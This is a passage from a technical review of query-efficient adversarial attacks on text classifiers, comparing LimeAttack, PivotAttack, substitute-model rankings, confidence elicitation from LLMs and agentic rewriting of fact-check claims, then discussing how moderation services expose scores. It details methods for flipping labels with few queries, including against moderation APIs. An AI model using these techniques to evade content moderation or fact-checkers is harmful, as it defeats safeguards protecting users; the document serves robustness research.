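LimeAttack is ahead in every case, but by less than three percentage points. Yahoo texts average 151 words, so making one masked copy per word would exceed the budget. LimeAttack must therefore have ranked the words in these texts using fewer copies.

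The limit on changes helps to preserve the meaning. Two people judged each of 200 altered MR reviews and chose the original label 76.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the unaltered reviews. Volunteers had chosen the original label for only 70.4% of LBA's MR texts, which had more words changed.

*LimeAttack* also compares its attack with TextFooler when neither has a query limit but both must change fewer than 10% of the words.

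| Target model and dataset | LimeAttack, labels only | TextFooler, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, MR | 62.5%, 269 queries | 60.9%, 52 queries |
| WordLSTM, MR | 61.2%, 253 queries | 65.8%, 50 queries |
| BERT, MR | 47.6%, 821 queries | 46.5%, 51 queries |
| WordCNN, SST-2 | 51.0%, 150 queries | 51.0%, 52 queries |
| WordCNN, AG News | 38.1%, 879 queries | 32.1%, 44 queries |
| WordLSTM, AG News | 35.4%, 975 queries | 30.5%, 47 queries |

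LimeAttack succeeded about as often as TextFooler on the movie reviews and more often on AG News, but it used between 3 and 21 times as many queries. Ranking the words cannot explain the difference, because both attacks use about one query per word to do it. Against BERT on MR, LimeAttack uses about 800 further queries to replace words, and TextFooler uses about 30. Hiding the scores therefore seems to add many more queries to choosing synonyms than to ranking words. However, some of the extra queries come from LimeAttack's beam, which an attacker with scores could also use to find more successful changes.

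LIME offers no clear advantage to an attacker who does see scores. When LIME replaced single-word deletions in a score-based attack on BERT with the MR dataset, the success rate stayed nearly the same and the share of words changed rose from 16.3% to 17.4%.

### PivotAttack's search for words that hold the label

A linear model gives each word a fixed coefficient, but the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore explains a prediction with a set of words that almost guarantees it, even if the rest of the text changes. In "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" together almost guarantee a positive label, though neither does so alone.

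PivotAttack, the attack by Liang and colleagues, looks for such a set and then tries to replace the words in it. It measures a set S by its retention precision, the probability that the label of X stays the same in a randomly masked copy Z that keeps every word in S:

*p*(S) = P(*f*(Z) = *f*(X) | Z keeps S).

In the example review, with half of the other words masked, *p* is 0.75 for the empty set and for "thin", and 1 for "superb" and for "moving". PivotAttack repeatedly adds the word that raises *p* most until *p* reaches 0.85, so here it would stop after one word. In one MR example, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone did not reach the threshold, so the attack added "character".

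For single words, this is the same measure as before on a different scale. Keeping "superb" raises *p* by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1, which is half the difference of 0.5 in the first table. With half the words masked, the two measures always rank single words in the same order. PivotAttack can find something LIME misses only when it adds a second word.

PivotAttack decides which sets to test using a method for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machine that pays best in as few plays as possible. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query about a masked copy is a play that earns a reward of 1 if the label stays the same and 0 otherwise.

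The algorithm, KL-LUCB, calculates confidence bounds for each set. If the label stayed the same in a share *p* of N copies, the bounds are the lowest and highest values of *q* that satisfy

N · *d*(*p*, *q*) < β, where *d*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

A larger β widens the bounds. With β = 3, a set that kept the label in 8 of 10 copies has bounds of 0.42 and 0.98, and one that kept it in 80 of 100 has bounds of 0.69 and 0.89. In the *Anchors* version, each step tests the leader, which is the set with the highest estimate, and the rival with the highest upper bound, because these two are the most likely to affect the choice. PivotAttack first divides the sets into those above and below its threshold of 0.85, then tests one uncertain set from each group. The comparison ends when the rival's upper bound is at most ε above the leader's lower bound. The chosen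 set is then within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the settings. Ribeiro and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 for *Anchors*, so the chosen set is within 0.1 of the best with a probability of at least 95%. Liang and colleagues used ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, so the chosen set is within 0.9 of the best with a probability of at least 15%. Any set of words from the example review would meet that standard, since none has a retention precision below 0.75. Liang and colleagues probably chose such loose settings because the search may use at most 80 of the attack's 100 queries, which is less than one query per word for a 133-word Yelp review.

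### Early rejection and replacement

Before the search, PivotAttack submits five randomly masked copies of the text and gives up if the label seems too stable. If all five labels match the original, the lower bound on the chance of keeping the label is δ^(1/5), which is 0.97 for δ = 0.85 but would be only 0.55 for δ = 0.05. Each masked copy of the example review has a 75% chance of staying positive, so the chance that all five do is 0.75⁵, or 24%. The attack could therefore give up on a review that needs only two changes.

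Liang and colleagues found that, with a budget of 300 queries, early rejection improved the success rate from 13.8% to 15.2% on Yelp and from 47.9% to 49.8% on MR. This is surprising if each text has its own budget, because giving up on one text would not free queries for another. Perhaps the success rate leaves out the rejected texts.

To alter the text, PivotAttack takes up to 50 close synonyms for each word in the chosen set and prefers the version whose meaning is closest to the original. If queries remain, it moves on to other words, starting with those that had the highest retention precision in the search. The limit on the share of words changed depends on how many queries are left:

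*h* = min(*h*_max, 0.1 + remaining queries / text length).

With 20 queries left for an 18-word review, the second term is 1.2, so the fixed maximum *h*_max alone determines the limit. The limit approaches 10% only when the budget has almost run out.

### Sufficient words and necessary words

Replacing a set of words that is sufficient to keep a label does not necessarily change the label. In the example review, keeping "superb" guarantees a positive label, but deleting it leaves the label positive because "moving" also guarantees one.

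Suppose the classifier required a sum above 2 for a positive label. The review, with its sum of 3, would still be positive, but "superb" and "moving" would both be necessary, because replacing either with a word of weight 0 would change the label. Neither would be sufficient alone, since each gives at most 2, so the smallest sufficient set would contain both.

A label stays the same as long as one sufficient set is intact, so an attacker has to break every sufficient set to change it. PivotAttack prefers the smallest sufficient set, which can lead it to the wrong target. If a review has ten favourable words and each is sufficient on its own, replacing any one of them does not change the label. A text close to the decision boundary has large sufficient sets but is the easiest to attack. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than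 $50,000. One prediction was so close to the boundary that almost any change reversed it, and the set that guaranteed the prediction contained nine of the person's characteristics. In such a case, an attacker hardly needs to search for the right feature.

PivotAttack can partly recover from a bad choice because it continues with words outside the set. In the example review, "moving" has the same retention precision as "superb", so it would come next. But Liang and colleagues found that the order of the remaining words hardly matters. When they randomized it, the success rate against WordLSTM fell only from 16.8% to 16.6% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 50.2% on MR.

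They also asked ten computer science students to compare the words that PivotAttack and LimeAttack chose, and the students generally found PivotAttack's choices more reasonable. In a favourable review that begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack chose "even" and "it". The first pair clearly explains the sentiment better. However, an attacker needs the words that the classifier relies on, and these can look unreasonable to people, as with "Posting" and "Host", which LIME found.

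### PivotAttack's results with 100 queries

Liang and colleagues compared PivotAttack with LimeAttack and six other label-only attacks. The six include HyGloadAttack, which starts from random replacements, and VIWHard, which chooses words using a model the attacker owns. The table shows success rates with 100 queries.

| Target model and dataset | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | Best of the other six |
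|---|---|---|---|
| WordLSTM, Yelp | 16.8% | 11.9% | 14.5% (TextHacker) |
| WordLSTM, MR | 50.6% | 48.3% | 47.3% (VIWHard) |
| BERT, Yelp | 9.7% | 7.2% | 9.7% (HyGloadAttack) |
| BERT, Yahoo | 39.7% | 36.6% | 39.0% (VIWHard) |
| BERT, MR | 47.5% | 40.1% | 41.3% (HyGloadAttack) |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Yelp | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% (TextHacker) |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Yahoo | 46.2% | 41.3% | 45.8% (HyGloadAttack) |
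| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, MR | 32.1% | 30.0% | 29.6% (TextHacker) |

PivotAttack is first or tied for first in every row, but usually by a small margin. On Yelp, every attack fails on more than 90% of texts against BERT and more than 96% against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. Guo and colleagues, who did not limit the share of words changed, reported far higher success rates. LimeAttack's 40.1% success rate against BERT on MR is well above the 29.2% in its own paper. The success rates of four other attacks that appear in both papers are also 10 to 12 percentage points higher, so the target model or the limits on changes probably differed.

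The results give little support to Liang and colleagues' explanation that PivotAttack leads because it finds words that work together, especially in long texts. Its largest lead in the table, 6.2 percentage points, is against BERT on MR, where it changed an average of 5.9% of the words. That is about one word in an 18-word review, so few of these successes can have depended on a combination of words. Against BERT on Yahoo, it changed about three words per text and led by 0.7 percentage points.

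PivotAttack's flexible limit on changes may explain some of its lead. With a fixed limit of 10%, its success rate against WordLSTM fell to 14.4% on Yelp and 47.2% on MR. LimeAttack's rate on MR was 48.3%, so it did better than PivotAttack under the same conditions if the other attacks were also held to a fixed 10%.

### How much finding the right words is worth

The most direct test replaced PivotAttack's chosen set with a random one and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Against WordLSTM, the success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR. The random version still beat six of the seven rival attacks on Yelp and four on MR.

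PivotAttack kept 82% of its successes on Yelp and 91% on MR when it chose words at random. LimeAttack, with a budget of 1,000 queries, kept 77% of its successes against BERT on MR when it ranked words at random. Random choice reduced TextFooler's successes much more, leaving only about a quarter of them against BERT on MR.

Part of the reason is that rankings based on so few labels contain many errors, so choosing words at random instead does less harm. The tests also differ in how many words the attack had to choose correctly. TextFooler changed about three words per MR review, and its random version could change no more than the same share of words. PivotAttack and LimeAttack succeed mostly on reviews that one replacement can flip, and if the first word fails, they can try others until they run out of queries.

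A rough calculation shows why searching for influential words adds so little on short texts. Suppose an MR review has ten content words and the attacker has 100 queries. Without the search, the attacker can try ten synonyms for each word. If the search uses 80 queries, only 20 remain, so even if it always finds the right word, the attacker can try just 20 synonyms for that word instead of ten.

On a Yelp review with 60 content words, an attacker who skips the search can try fewer than two synonyms per word, so knowing the right word would be far more valuable. But 80 labels are too few to identify it reliably among 60. Consistent with this, the search increased the number of successes by 23% on Yelp and by 10% on MR. Liang and colleagues do not say whether the random version also spent queries on a search. If it did, these gains overstate the search's benefit, because an attacker who skipped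 it could have used those queries to try more synonyms.

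## Replacing a hidden score: substitute models and a model's stated confidence

An attacker who can query only a few labels often can't identify a text's influential words from those labels alone, but may not have to work them out from scratch for every text. "Superb" probably supports a positive label in most sentiment classifiers, so the attacker can learn which words matter from a substitute model, a word list or attacks on other texts. If the target is a language model, the attacker can also prompt it to state its confidence.

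### Ranking words on a substitute model

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, replaced TextFooler's deletion queries with a ranking from a substitute model. The attacker needs a labelled dataset for a similar task, such as restaurant reviews for an attack on movie reviews, and trains two networks on it together. The first, called the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each text. The second tries to predict the text's label from those words alone. Training looks for the selector E that maximises

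I(X_S; Y), with S drawn from E(X).

X_S stands for the selected words and Y for the label. I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the words reduces uncertainty about the label. The attacker then discards the second network and ranks the words of a new text by the selector's internal scores. A selector trained on restaurant reviews has probably learned to pick words like "superb", and will pick them in a movie review too. This ranking takes no queries, however long the text is.

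The rest of the attack works like TextFooler and needs the target's scores to choose synonyms, so it can't run as published against a service that returns only labels. Its results still show how well a word ranking from another model works.

| Target model and dataset | Queries: TextFooler | Queries: Explain2Attack | Words changed: TextFooler | Words changed: Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
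| BERT, IMDB | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 444.0 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| BERT, MR | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| WordCNN, MR | 112.8 | 108.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| WordLSTM, MR | 117.5 | 114.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The two attacks were about equally successful, with the target's accuracy afterwards never differing by more than 0.6 percentage points. Deleting each word of an average IMDB review in turn takes TextFooler about 215 queries. Explain2Attack skips all of them, but its total was only 107, 40 and 60 queries lower, so it must have used between 108 and 176 more queries than TextFooler on trying synonyms. This is probably because the substitute model's ranking sometimes puts the wrong words first, and the attack then has to change more words to succeed. On MR, where ranking takes only about 20 queries, the extra synonym queries cancel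 out almost the whole saving.

Hossam and colleagues also report queries per changed word, which fell from 52.5 to 39.7 for BERT on IMDB. This is a poor measure of efficiency, since an attack can lower the number by changing words unnecessarily. They report results only for the substitute dataset that worked best against each target, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one that was.

A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2021), trains the substitute to imitate the target. The attacker submits many texts to the target and trains the two networks to minimise the squared difference between the substitute's output and the scores the target returns. Queries per attack fell in five of eight comparisons. In the worst case, WordLSTM on IMDB, they rose from 440 to 653.

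The query counts per attack do not include the queries used to train the substitute. In one version, the attacker submits 5,000 IMDB reviews to WordCNN for training and then saves about 20 queries per attack (382.6 instead of 402.5), so it takes about 250 attacks to save as many queries as the training used. An attacker who cannot see scores could train the substitute on the target's labels instead, but Hossam and colleagues did not test this.

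VIWHard, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is a label-only attack that uses an "important-word discriminator", a model that judges which words matter. Liang and colleagues say it uses masked language models, which predict hidden words from their context, and scores each word separately. An attacker can run such a model locally, so choosing words this way need not take any queries, whereas LimeAttack uses up to one per word. In the tests with 100 queries, VIWHard succeeded about as often as LimeAttack against BERT on Yahoo and WordLSTM on MR. If VIWHard does choose words without queries, it saves those queries with little loss of success on these datasets.

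All these substitutes need suitable training data. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, try to reduce this need by using public pretrained models and clustering to build a dataset from the victim's texts alone.

### Word lists and lessons from earlier attacks

The simplest prior is part of speech, which TextDecepter uses to rank words without any queries.

Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021), in *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, train a small convolutional network on texts from the same source as the target's. They use it to build a word list, giving every word in the vocabulary one importance value based on how strongly its vector activates the network's filters. The calculation ignores the sign of each contribution, so "superb" and "awful" can both rank high. To attack a text, they swap two middle letters in each of up to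 40 of its highest-ranked words.

They compared this list with DeepWordBug's ranking, which they computed on their own recurrent network, so neither method queried the target. On IMDB, the list reduced accuracy slightly less than the ranking did, by under one percentage point on average. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, which the classifiers sorted into 20 topics, it reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more. It was also 39 times faster on 40,000 texts. But when they used the IMDB list to attack Stack Overflow questions, it did worse than choosing words at random, since words that express opinions about films are little help in telling whether a question is about Python or Java.

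Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, learn from successful attacks which words to replace and also what to replace them with. They first run the score-based attack PWWS on about 10,000 training texts and record every replacement. The value of replacing word *w* with synonym *v* is

A(*w*, *v*) = P(*w*, *v*) × I(*w*, *v*),

where P is the share of occurrences of *w* that the attack replaced with *v*, and I is the average fall in the model's output for the correct class. Suppose "superb" occurs 50 times in positive reviews and PWWS replaced it with "grand" 20 times, lowering the output by an average of 1.5. Then A is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If it chose "excellent" only five times, with an average fall of 0.2, A is 0.02. The attacker now has a reason to prefer "grand" before submitting anything.

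To attack a new text, the guided version replaces words in order of their highest value of A and checks the label after each replacement. If the label hasn't changed by the end, it tries other replacements at random, favouring those with high values. Once the text is misclassified, it restores original words for up to 20 rounds. The query-free version replaces the top 25% of words without querying the classifier. The results below are for BERT.

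| Attack | IMDB: success, queries, words changed | MR: success, queries, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS, with scores | 100.0%, 4,681, 2.6% | 88.9%, 398, 10.7% |
| Guided, labels only | 99.9%, 28, 3.0% | 89.3%, 25, 11.9% |
| Query-free | 98.7%, 0, up to 25% | 68.3%, 0, up to 25% |

The guided attack succeeded on 71.6% of MR reviews with a budget of only four queries per text. LBA, which needs no preparation, succeeded on 90.7% with 50 queries. The two groups attacked different copies of BERT, but earlier attacks seem to help most when the budget is very small.

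These query counts exclude the queries used to record attacks on the training texts. If the MR training texts took as many queries per text as the test texts, that recording took about 3.8 million queries, all of which returned scores. The guided attack uses 373 fewer queries per text than PWWS, so it would need roughly 10,000 attacks to make up for the recording. A label-only service wouldn't return those scores, so the attacker would have to learn the values on another model, and they might not work on the service.

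### Transferring a ranking or a finished text

An attacker can transfer a finished adversarial text from the substitute model, or only the substitute's information about the text's words. Finished texts transfer badly. Maheshwary and colleagues used their genetic attack to alter IMDB reviews so that they fooled one model, then submitted the altered reviews to two others.

| Altered to fool | Submitted to | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered texts |
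|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordCNN | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| BERT | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| WordCNN | BERT | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| WordCNN | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| WordLSTM | BERT | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| WordLSTM | WordCNN | 89.2% | 73.6% |

The attack reduced the accuracy of the models it queried to at most 1.1%. The other models kept an accuracy of 73.6% to 86.9%, so the altered texts caused them to misclassify only about 3% to 17% of the reviews they had previously classified correctly.

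Attacks that keep the text very similar to the original may transfer especially badly. The genetic attack maximises this similarity, so its texts usually lie just beyond the decision boundary of the model it queried. Another model with a slightly different boundary can therefore still classify them correctly.

Suppose the attacker's substitute gives "superb" a weight of +2, "moving" +1.5 and "thin" −2, so the example review has a sum of 1.5. Replacing "superb" with "grand", which has a weight of 0, lowers the sum to −0.5 and changes the substitute's label to negative. On the real target, the same text still has a sum of 1 and a positive label, so the attack fails if the attacker submits only this text. The substitute's ranking is still correct, because "superb" and "moving" are the most influential words in both models. If the attacker then replaces "moving" with "stirring", the target's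 label changes to negative on the second query.

Yu and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer on MR. The guided attack succeeded on 89% to 95% of texts against the model it queried, which was BERT, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) or an LSTM. When they submitted its finished texts to the other two models, only 23% to 45% succeeded. In another test, they learned the replacement values on their own three models, then attacked Amazon's sentiment service using only its labels. This succeeded on 96% of 50 reviews. The two tests had different targets, and the second combined values from several models and datasets, so they don't isolate the benefit of transferring a ranking. The gap is still large, and a ranking lets the attacker keep changing words until the target's label flips.

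The query-free attack falls in between, because it transfers the ranking but can't correct errors. Against BERT, it succeeded on 68.3% of MR texts with values learned on BERT, 48.2% with values from ALBERT and 44.7% with values from the LSTM.

A ranking can also carry over between datasets for the same task. Against BERT, the guided attack succeeded on 88.1% of MR reviews with values learned on SST-2, compared with 89.3% using values from MR itself and 75.6% using values from IMDB. Marzban and colleagues' list failed on Stack Overflow because it came from a different task. Explain2Attack, which used Yelp reviews to attack classifiers of IMDB reviews, also suggests that the task matters more than the source of the texts.

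### Asking a language model for its confidence

When the classifier is a large language model, an attacker sees only its written answer unless the service exposes token probabilities. But that answer can include the model's own estimate of its confidence. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses these estimates in place of scores.

In their method, the attacker sends the model two prompts for each SST-2 or AG News text. In the first, the attacker asks for 20 guesses at the label. In the second, the attacker repeats the guesses and asks for a confidence in each one, from "lowest" to "highest". The attacker then converts these words into values from 1 to 5 and adds them up by class. Each class's score is its share of the total. Suppose the model guesses "positive" 15 times with "high" confidence (4 points each) and "negative" five times with "low" confidence (2 points each).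 The totals are 60 and 10, so positive has a score of 60/70, or 0.86. This example omits the small constants added in the published formula.

The attack selects up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each, keeping a replacement if it lowers the score of the current label. In one SST-2 review, replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the negative score from 0.13 to 0.33. The label stayed positive, so a label-only attacker would have seen no effect. Replacing "look" with "heed" then raised the negative score to 0.78 and changed the label.

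Formento and colleagues checked the scores on 500 texts per dataset. If a model is well calibrated, answers with a score of about 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

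| Model | SST-2: error, AUROC | AG News: error, AUROC | StrategyQA: error, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.126, 0.97 | 0.138, 0.93 | 0.049, 0.66 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.154, 0.95 | 0.122, 0.88 | 0.130, 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.029, 0.97 | 0.064, 0.93 | 0.230, 0.74 |

An attacker needs a score that falls when the margin shrinks, even if the value itself is wrong. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. Llama 3 answers about 60% of StrategyQA questions correctly, so if it gave every answer a score of 0.6, its calibration error would be close to zero, but the scores would be the same for right and wrong answers.

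Deletion tests provide more direct evidence that stated confidence does this. When Formento and colleagues ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the stated confidence, instead of picking words at random, the success rate rose in five of six comparisons. Against Llama 3 on SST-2, the success rate rose from 19.7% to 28.3%, and the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 26 to 36. Against Mistral on AG News, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 49.6%, and the average number of queries from 43 to 69. The exception was Llama 3 on StrategyQA, where the success rate fell from 45.7% to 44.8%.

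The next table compares the basic version, which picks words at random, with two label-only attacks. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Target and dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 8.4%, 171 queries | 9.7%, 83 queries | 19.7%, 26 queries |
| Llama 3, AG News | 19.4%, 100 queries | 26.7%, 153 queries | 30.7%, 42 queries |
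| Llama 3, StrategyQA | 24.7%, 52 queries | 29.7%, 20 queries | 45.7%, 11 queries |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 16.1%, 184 queries | 14.1%, 73 queries | 17.9%, 25 queries |
| Mistral, AG News | 26.4%, 77 queries | 20.0%, 159 queries | 38.3%, 43 queries |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 26.2%, 46 queries | 31.0%, 21 queries | 39.3%, 11 queries |

The attack that uses stated confidence does best in every row, but the query counts make it look better than it should. SSPAttack used an average of 11 queries per text against Llama 3 on SST-2, counting failures, and the confidence attack used 22. SSPAttack's failed runs must therefore have ended after about three queries each, presumably because the random start didn't change the label. Trying more random starts with the unused queries might have narrowed the gap. The confidence attack also needs two prompts for each altered text, so it may have sent up to twice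 as many prompts as the counts show if each pair was counted as one query.

GPT-4o was harder to fool. Using its stated confidence helped here too, but the attack still failed on most texts. On SST-2, SSPAttack succeeded on 5.3% of texts and the confidence attack on 14.6%. With deletion ranking, more synonyms and up to ten changed words, the confidence attack's success rate rose to 28.4%, at an average of 108 queries per success. On AG News, the same improvements raised its success rate from 9.2% to 14.8%, but the attack needed 412 queries per success.

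Formento and colleagues tried two other ways of getting a score. One is to ask the model for a single guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. This is simpler, but it reduced the success rate against Llama 3 from 45.7% to 25.9% on StrategyQA and from 19.7% to 16.7% on SST-2. A single number is probably too coarse to reflect small changes in the text. The other is to ask for the label 20 times, with the model set to answer partly at random, and count how often each label comes up. The model doesn't have to state its confidence, and the calibration error on SST-2 was lower (0.052 for Llama 3), but this takes 20 calls for every altered text.

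The method works only if the attacker can write the prompts. If a moderation service inserts a comment into its own fixed prompt and returns "allowed" or "blocked", the attacker cannot ask a second question. The experiments also took the classifier's label from the 20 guesses, choosing the class with the highest combined score. Formento and colleagues did not test whether the altered texts also change the answer when someone asks the model for a single label, as an ordinary service would.

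### Rewriting whole sentences

An attacker who rewrites the whole text doesn't need to know which words are influential. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) attacks four fact-checking systems that search for evidence about a political claim and then classify the claim as true or false. The attacker sees only this label and has ten queries per claim.

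The attack uses two copies of GPT-4o. The first rewrites the claim, and automated checks test whether the meaning is the same and the text reads well. If the rewrite fails a check or doesn't change the label, the second copy reviews all previous attempts and writes new instructions for the first. A simpler version repeats the original instructions up to ten times and uses the labels only as a signal to stop. The table gives the success rates on a sample of 500 claims.

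| Fact-checking system | Best word-level attack, via a substitute | Repeated rewriting | Rewriting with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Most of the success comes from trying several fluent rewrites. Revising the instructions adds 10 percentage points against ICL and at most about 5 against the other systems. ClaimBuster is an older system that matches keywords, and Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, so a rewrite often succeeded just by making the evidence harder to find.

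The comparison puts word-level attacks at a disadvantage. TextFooler and three other score-based attacks had to run on a substitute model and then transfer their finished texts to the target, and such transfers usually fail. They also had only ten queries each, although an attacker can query a substitute without limit. Bethany and colleagues did not test attacks such as LBA or the guided attack of Yu, Chen and He, which could have used the true/false answers directly.

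It is also unclear how many rewrites kept the claim's meaning. Successful ones often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", and a false claim may become defensible once it says only that something might be true. GPT-4o judged whether the central assertion was unchanged, but no human checked the successful rewrites. When Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify the rewrites and remove ambiguous qualifiers before classification, the success rate against ICL fell from 30.4% to 10.6%. Some of the original successes may therefore have depended on hedges that changed what the claim asserted, although the simplification also made the sentences shorter and plainer.

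## Returning labels only, rounding scores or distorting them

A service can make influential words harder to find by withholding its scores, rounding them or falsifying them. All three measures also affect honest customers, many of whom need the scores for their own decisions.

### What services return

OpenAI offers a free moderation service that returns an overall flag, a yes/no answer for each of 13 categories such as harassment and violence, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Developers can also request these scores together with a response from GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's language models. Google's service scores 16 categories from 0.00 to 1.00, and the sample response in Google Cloud's *Moderate text* shows two decimals. A second version of the model adds severity scores for some categories, according to Google Cloud's reference page *Method*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business,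 has a detector that returns a score for each type of toxic content and an overall toxicity score.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service instead returns severity levels, rating text from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can also choose a shorter scale, on which 0 and 1 become 0, 2 and 3 become 2, and so on. The shorter scale was the default in the 2023 interface that Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* describes. Microsoft's filters around the language models it hosts use the levels safe, low, medium and high.

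Some language-model interfaces have also let developers request the probability of each token in an answer, which an attacker could use as a score.

None of these four moderation services returns only a label, which supports Moraffah and Liu's view that scores are the most common output. But while a website's operator sees the scores, a person who posts a comment there usually sees only whether it appears. The poster may be able to get the scores too by opening an account with the same moderation service, in which case the website can keep only its threshold secret.

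Operators need scores because they disagree about what to block. A children's forum may remove comments that a news site would publish, and Google Cloud tells customers to test which thresholds suit their business. OpenAI suggests using the flag for a first decision and the scores for logs, audits and queues for human review. Researchers use scores as measurements, and many relied on Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research on language, society and language models.

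### Returning only labels

Without scores, TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug, PWWS and BinarySelect cannot run as published. Explain2Attack can still rank words on its substitute model but cannot choose synonyms. Attacks that start from a misclassified text, such as LBA, work as before, and so do LimeAttack, PivotAttack and TextDecepter. Hiding scores therefore forces the attacker to change methods. This can require many more queries, as LimeAttack used 3 to 21 times as many as TextFooler, but not always, since label-only attacks succeeded more often than TextFooler when both were limited to the same small number of queries.

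A service that hides its scores also has to be careful about letting customers choose the threshold. The example review has a score of 0.953. If the attacker can raise the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.9, the review becomes a boundary text. Deleting either "superb" or "moving" lowers the score to 0.731 and changes the label, while deleting any other word does not. The attacker can also find the score to within about 0.001 by binary search, using ten queries with different thresholds.

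Moraffah and Liu measured how much scores help an attacker who rewrites whole sentences. Their attack uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn a sentence into a vector and a vector back into a sentence. It adds random noise δ to the original's vector, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ, and submits the resulting sentences to the target. It then adjusts μ to reduce

max(0, log *p*(X′, *y*) − log *p*(X′, *z*)) + λ*D*(X, X′),

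where *y* is the original label, *z* is the highest-scoring other class and *D* measures the difference in meaning. Each round uses 20 rewrites, and μ shifts towards the noise that produced the lowest values. After 50 rounds, the attack has used 1,000 queries. With labels only, a round in which all 20 rewrites keep the original label provides no information about which of them came closest to changing it.

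They compared this search with three simpler ones. The blind search submits nothing to the target. The label search tries rewrites until one changes the label, and the lowest-score search picks the rewrite with the lowest score for the original class. They repeated the comparison with rewrites generated in two other ways, by a paraphrasing model and by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic sentences. The table shows success rates against BERT.

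| Dataset and source of rewrites | Blind | Labels | Lowest score | Score-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, autoencoder | 69.1% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| AG News, GAN | 62.9% | 70.2% | 73.1% | – |
| AG News, paraphrases | 63.4% | 68.1% | 75.2% | – |
| IMDB, autoencoder | 40.1% | 45.9% | 52.3% | 62.2% |
| IMDB, GAN | 38.9% | 44.6% | 57.4% | – |
| IMDB, paraphrases | 38.2% | 42.9% | 54.7% | – |

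With the autoencoder, the attack's success rate is 5.8 percentage points lower on AG News and 16.3 points lower on IMDB when the search uses labels instead of scores. The label search succeeds 93% as often as the score-guided search on AG News and 74% as often on IMDB. Even the blind search succeeds on at least 38% of texts, so many texts would still be open to attack if the classifier's outputs were all withheld.

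The scores alone can't explain all of the difference between the label and lowest-score searches. IMDB has two classes, so if any rewrite in a set changes the label, the one with the lowest score for the original class does too. Two searches that chose from the same rewrites would therefore have the same success rate, but the lowest-score search's rate is 6 to 13 points higher. It may have tried more rewrites, or it may have built further rewrites on the best one so far, and the second would be a real advantage of having scores. Moraffah and Liu give a limit of 1,000 queries for the score-guided search but no query counts for the other searches.

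The success rates also include rewrites that may have changed the text's meaning. The rewrites' average similarity to the originals ranged from 0.44 to 0.72, well below the minimum of 0.9 required in some tests of word-level attacks. The score-guided search had the highest average similarity on both datasets, so its lead is probably not due to looser rewriting.

### Rounding the scores

Rounding hides small changes in a score while still giving customers a score they can set thresholds on. How much it hides depends on the margin. If a review has four favourable words of weight +2 and no unfavourable ones, its margin is 8 and its score is 0.9997. Deleting one of the four lowers the score to 0.9975. Both scores round to 1.00 at two decimals, so the attacker can't tell the favourable words from the others. In the example review, which has a margin of 3, deleting "superb" lowers the rounded score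 from 0.95 to 0.73, so rounding doesn't hide the word's effect.

In this model, the rounded score is 1 whenever the sum is above a certain level. Deleting a word of weight +2 has no visible effect if the sum stays above that level.

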